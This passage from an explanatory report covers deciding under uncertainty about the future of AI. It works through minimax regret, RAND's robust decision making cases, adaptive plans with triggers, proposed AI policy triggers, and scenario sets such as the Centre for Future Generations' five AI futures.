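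Sandberg shared this intuition, but his model did not support it, because diminishing returns alone do not justify an even spread. With square-root returns, a hundredfold difference in effort is right when one future is ten times as likely as the other. Hanson's complaint would therefore hold only if brain emulation had been more than a tenth as likely as other AI.

Sandberg then dropped the assumption that the foundation knows the true odds. When its estimates are pure noise, an even split is best. If the foundation divides its effort 90–10 between two futures without knowing which deserves the larger share, its average payoff is (0.95 + 0.32) / 2, or about 0.63, compared with 0.71 for an even split. Diminishing returns make the loss from guessing wrong larger than the gain from guessing right.

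Even poor estimates are worth using, though. When Sandberg averaged the true probabilities with random ones, making each estimate half noise, the best share of effort was still roughly proportional to the square of the estimated probability. Effort should be proportional to the estimated probability itself when the estimates are about three-quarters noise, and spread more evenly only when they are noisier still.

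Sandberg concludes that Hanson is right, because there are so many possible futures and better estimates are so hard to get. This is reasonable for scenarios a century away, where nobody has shown that forecasts beat chance, but weaker for the next few years of AI, where some evidence exists. The foundation could also pay for research to improve its estimates of the odds. If it spends 10% of its budget this way, the remaining 90% yields √0.9, or about 95%, of the original payoff, so the research has to improve how the money is divided enough to make up for the loss. In Sandberg's simulations, this was worthwhile when information was cheap, but the gains were modest.

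Hanson himself put the advice more moderately in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019. He said futurists should study scenarios roughly in proportion to their likelihood, with extra weight for extreme consequences. In *Prioritizing Concrete Proposals*, he adds that people should ask whether somebody could adopt a specific policy that would make a good scenario more likely. One of his examples is a future in which natural selection raises birth rates. People he polled thought it fairly likely and easy to influence, but he argues that existing genes have already largely determined whether it will happen.

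### Choosing a plan without odds

The odds may be so contested that the council refuses to use any. Suppose it has three plans for its budget and considers two futures. The payoffs below are invented. Regret is how far a plan's payoff falls short of the best plan's payoff in the future that happens.

| Plan | Payoff, stable future | Payoff, discontinuous future | Regret, stable | Regret, discontinuous | Largest regret |
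|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-payback investment | 100 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Preparation for an AI shock | 40 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Staged plan | 80 | 55 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the staged plan. The staged plan falls short of the best plan in both futures, but never by more than 20 points.

A council that did use odds would often agree on a plan, even if its members disagreed about the odds. If the chance of a break is q, the expected payoffs are 100 − 90q for the long-payback investment, 40 + 30q for preparation and 80 − 25q for the staged plan. The staged plan is best when q is between about 31% and 73%, so a councillor who thinks a break in AI has a 35% chance and another who thinks it has a 70% chance can both vote for it.

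Another rule, max-min, selects the plan with the best worst case. Here it also selects the staged plan, whose worst result is 55 points. But max-min can be far too cautious. If one plan yields 100 points in a stable future and 10 in a break, and another yields 11 in both, max-min selects the second, giving up 89 points in one future to gain 1 in the other. Minimax regret selects the first. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, also finds that max-min is often too conservative.

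Climate researchers use minimax regret when they disagree about which model is right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain numbers within each model but assigns no odds to the different model structures. It then selects the policy whose largest regret across those structures is smallest. This is a sensible compromise because scientists may have good evidence about the range of a number but no agreed way to judge how likely a whole theory is to be right.

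A weakness of minimax regret is that adding a plan the council rejects can change its choice among the other plans. Suppose a fourth plan, an all-out bet on AI, pays 0 in a stable future and 130 in a break. The best possible payoff in a break is now 130, so the staged plan's regret there rises from 15 to 75. Preparation for an AI shock now has the lowest maximum regret of the four plans, at 60. The council would therefore switch from the staged plan to preparation, although the payoffs of those two plans haven't changed.

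Defenders can say that the new plan shows how much the council could have gained. But a clever official can also change the decision by adding a plan to the list. The council can protect itself by agreeing on the list before anyone calculates regrets, then checking whether removing any losing plan changes the decision.

### Testing a plan against hundreds of futures

Real plans involve many uncertainties at once, and two futures cannot represent them. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed towards the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues to predict the coming war with the combat simulations they had built. The modellers declined, saying that their models were meant to provide insight. RAND researchers later developed robust decision making, a method that uses models nobody trusts to make predictions.

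Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the method as running the analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan, look for futures in which it fails, and try to fix it, whereas they usually predict the future first and then find the best plan for it.

The main example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. In 2005 it adopted a 25-year plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, without considering climate change. RAND helped the agency test the plan two years later.

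Managers and local people first agreed on goals, possible actions and the main uncertainties. They counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. RAND then ran a computer model of the water system under 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, the cost of imported water, and how well the agency would carry out its plan. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

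Next, the analysts searched the results for what the failures had in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the share of it reaching underground stores had to fall by at least 3%, and climate change had to reduce imported water by more than expected. This was much more useful than a list of everything that might go wrong, because the managers now knew what to watch.

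In the last step, they compared ways to repair the plan. RAND tested a version that started with the same projects. Every five years, the agency would check whether the expected gap between supply and demand had passed a set limit, and add projects if it had. This change alone cut the failures from about 120 to 30. The agency chose this version with some extra recycling and water storage at the start, which left 25 failures. Adding more early projects would have removed almost all the remaining failures, but those projects were harder to carry out.

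Lempert and colleagues report that the process won support even from customers who doubted climate change. Customers had to agree only that the agency should respond if water ran short, which did not require accepting a climate forecast. But the figures come from simulations in which the agency always notices the gap and acts. A real agency may lack the money or postpone an unpopular decision, so 30 failures is probably too low.

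### Deciding in advance when to change course

The water agency's plan is an adaptive plan. To write one, planners list the assumptions it depends on and ask which could fail during its lifetime. They take the early steps that make sense in most futures, choose signposts to monitor, and set a trigger, the level at which they will reconsider or act. They also prepare the response, since a trigger is useless if nobody has the land, money or legal power to act on it.

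For the port, the council could build one quay now, buy enough land for three more, and start each extension when traffic reaches a set share of capacity. If an extension takes five years, that share has to be low enough to leave room for traffic growth during construction.

| Yearly growth in cargo | Growth during five years of building | Latest trigger, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 91% |
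| 5% | 28% | 78% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 20% | 149% | 40% |

A trigger of 90% works well if growth stays at 2%, but it comes far too late if automation pushes growth to 20%. Adaptive plans therefore handle slow surprises much better than fast ones. The council can prepare for a fast one by watching the growth rate as well as the level of traffic, or by getting planning permission and drawing up designs beforehand so that it can respond sooner.

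A signpost can be valuable even if it is often wrong. Suppose the council gives a break a 20% chance, so the long-payback investment in the earlier table is best, with an expected payoff of 82. Suppose also that a warning sign appears in 80% of futures with a break and 10% of those without one. If the sign appears, the chance of a break rises to 67%, and the staged plan becomes the best choice. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 5%, and the long-payback investment is still best. Waiting for the sign raises the expected payoff to about 88, even though a third of the warnings are false. The benefit disappears if waiting lowers the payoff by more than six points, or if the sign appears only after the council has to commit.

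### Triggers for AI

In their RAND report of April 2026, Sarma and colleagues apply this approach to AI. They advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and to set clear triggers for reassessing their plans. Their suggested triggers include the automation of more than half of AI research and AI becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks on its own.

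What should prompt action depends on the policy.

| Policy | What should prompt action | Assumption about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against dangerous AI | A demonstrated ability, even in an unreleased model | The shorter of the plausible timelines |
| Research, computing and training | Nothing; investment should be steady | None |
| Help for displaced workers | Measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity | Disruption takes years |

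The last row is the most fragile. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI could displace workers too quickly for retraining to help, and that governments need years to expand unemployment insurance. A government can wait for job losses before paying benefits, but it has to build the payment system much earlier.

Sarma and colleagues also consider a common argument for preparing early, that doing too little would be far worse than doing too much. But doing too much also causes harm. Premature rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage useful research without anyone knowing what was lost. The argument could also justify almost any amount of spending. Sarma and colleagues therefore favour measures that are useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts in government and building the capacity to test AI systems.

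*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes a similar way to set priorities. No government can afford all the capabilities that a broad set of AI crises would require. The paper recommends that governments first choose those that help in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the worst ones, then revisit the choice when conditions pass agreed signposts. It also notes that the US emergency agency FEMA already turns scenarios into a national list of capabilities. Without such a process, governments may respond to whichever risk is getting the most attention.

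A trigger for AI has to be measurable, and RAND's threshold for research is not yet precise enough. If AI wrote all the extra code in Anthropic's eightfold increase, it would account for seven-eighths of the total. Measured by code, AI would have passed the halfway mark, but people could still be choosing every experiment and interpreting every result. A government would have to decide in advance whether to count code, hours of work or decisions.

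Reviews also have to be frequent. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year. AI that can handle a one-week project at one annual review could handle a three-week project by the next, so the government would learn months late that AI had passed the threshold. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

They warn against treating these indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because it is hard to know beforehand what crossing a threshold will mean or which response will be right. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically.

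The warning is sensible, but a trigger that commits nobody to anything is easy to ignore. A government could instead commit to a procedure. If the threshold were passed, it would have to hold a public review within, say, thirty days, and modest precautions would start automatically unless ministers explained why they were unnecessary. Ministers could still use their judgement, but they would have to defend a decision not to act. This would still not be enough on the shortest timelines, because Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready in time.

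### Building a set of scenarios

Planners can test a plan only against futures that somebody has thought of. In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *The future of AI*, which describes five scenarios for advanced AI, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. In "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits. In "Big AI", a few companies control capable but imperfect systems. In "Diplomacy", a major accident slows development. In "Arms Race", the United States and China compete through state-backed projects, and in "Take-off", AI automates its own research.

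CFG began with 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most useful to policymakers and least dependent on each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. Nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it assumed there would be no arms race unless AI could automate AI research, which alone rules out a quarter of the combinations. It grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts.

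The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of the experts thought a long, tense standoff was also plausible, so "Arms Race" now has an ending for each.

Some of the omissions matter a great deal for policy. CFG left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policymakers, though it did not consider the omitted ones unlikely. A government that used these scenarios to test a ban on such models would see the harm the ban might prevent but would miss the futures in which the ban only does damage.

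The team also ruled out any future in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the United States leads China by less than a year, and there is no international agreement. These conditions are inconsistent if the leading developer is American. But if it is Chinese, the American lead is negative and so less than a year, which means the rule also excludes a future that many American and European officials would want to consider.

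Including more factors in a scenario analysis leaves fewer arbitrary omissions, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes one study of European competition law with 486 combinations and another of AI risk with 15,116,544. The first examined each factor separately, which misses how factors interact. For example, fast AI progress might be welcome if AI is easy to control but disastrous if it isn't. The second used a computer to find four clusters based on experts' judgments of which factor values were likely, so its scenarios are only as good as those judgments.

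Another way to deal with omitted futures is to generate scenarios automatically. A typical workshop produces three to five stories, according to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026). The paper's program instead starts from a description of who can do what to whom, then finds every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can produce. One test used relations among six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. With up to five events, the program generated eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Three of those wars, and no others among the six countries, had broken out by the start of 2026. In a test on shipping, the program found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

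These results are less impressive than real forecasts would be, because the researchers chose the countries and possible events after they knew what had happened. The program can combine the events it is given in unfamiliar ways, but it can't generate a kind of event that nobody has described, which seriously limits its use in planning for a technological break.

Scenario sets also go out of date. In "Plateau", AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026, which is when METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic. A planner could move the plateau to a later year, but shouldn't treat the published version as still possible.

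### Does scenario planning improve judgement?

Companies have used scenarios since the 1970s, but researchers have run few controlled tests of whether they help. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that students who worked through scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. In an experiment that Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf published in 2013, scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a problem was worded.

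In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested experts' views of long-range investments. Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. They came to favour an investment if it did well in a scenario they had studied and to reject it if it did badly, and they tended to prefer more flexible options. Flexibility is valuable if the experts had been underestimating uncertainty, but it also has a disadvantage. In the council's table, the staged plan loses 20 points if the future turns out to be stable.

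Other results on scenario planning are unfavourable. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found in 2019 that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could worsen their demand forecasts and the production decisions based on them. After working through scenarios, Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether scenario planning counters bias.

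Specialists in scenario planning are more positive. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) refer to its "proven advantages" for strategy and learning. But this group, which includes Schoemaker and Phadnis, teaches and studies the method. The favourable experiments mostly measured confidence, preferences or how good people thought their decisions were. No controlled study has followed organisations for decades to see whether those that used scenarios did better.

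Chermack and colleagues describe two cases which suggest that how an organisation uses scenarios matters as much as the scenarios themselves. One is a study of climate reports from 24 large Australian companies. Most gave few details of how they had built their scenarios, and only some could point to a resulting change in investment or strategy. Many seemed to build them because regulators or investors expected it.

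In 2005 the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which trains American astronauts, asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team produced three scenarios that took account of private companies and other countries entering human spaceflight. Many senior managers thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre kept its traditional role. In 2020 a private spacecraft carried NASA astronauts into orbit.

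The centre did eventually adopt one idea from the rejected scenarios, which was to coordinate the work of companies and foreign partners. According to the case study, which was co-written by someone who had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, the exercise prepared managers for this change. It may have, but the success of private rockets would have pushed them in the same direction anyway.

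### Extreme cases and hidden odds

Planners who refuse to use probabilities can give an absurd future as much influence as a likely one. Suppose the council adds a third future, a severe break in which the long-payback investment yields 0, the staged plan 20 and preparation 100. The staged plan's largest regret rises from 20 to 80, and preparation becomes the minimax-regret choice because its largest regret is still 60. The result is the same whether the severe break has a 10% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance.

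Counting failures, as the water agency did, avoids this problem, because an extreme case counts as only one of 200. But it gives all 200 cases equal weight. If RAND had sampled fewer dry futures, the original plan would have failed less often, and the case for changing it would have looked weaker. So 120 failures out of 200 does not mean a 60% chance of failure, although many readers will take it that way.

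Deciding which futures are plausible enough to include is also a judgement about odds, even if nobody writes down a number. CFG chose not to say how likely its scenarios were, but it calls futures without disruption unlikely in its summary and says there is no "business-as-usual scenario". Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies work in some futures and fail in others, so planners eventually have to decide which futures are likelier.

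The best way to handle disputed odds is to show how much they matter to the decision. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents robust decision making as a way to improve decisions rather than predictions, which it can do by identifying which beliefs would change people's choice. In 2007, for example, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the government helped insurers cover losses from large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

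RAND ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that two accounted for most of the difference in results: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. The law saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation except zero, which the two agencies had assumed. Nobody could predict what a future Congress would do, but members could judge whether it would pay nothing, and they renewed the law.

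The council can use its table in the same way. If some councillors put the chance of a break at 5% and others at 70%, their disagreement affects the choice. At 5%, the staged plan's expected payoff is about 17 points lower than the long-payback investment's, and at 70% it is about 26 points higher. No decision rule can remove that conflict, but the councillors don't need to agree on when transformative AI will arrive, only on whether the chance of a break during the life of the investment is above or below 31%.
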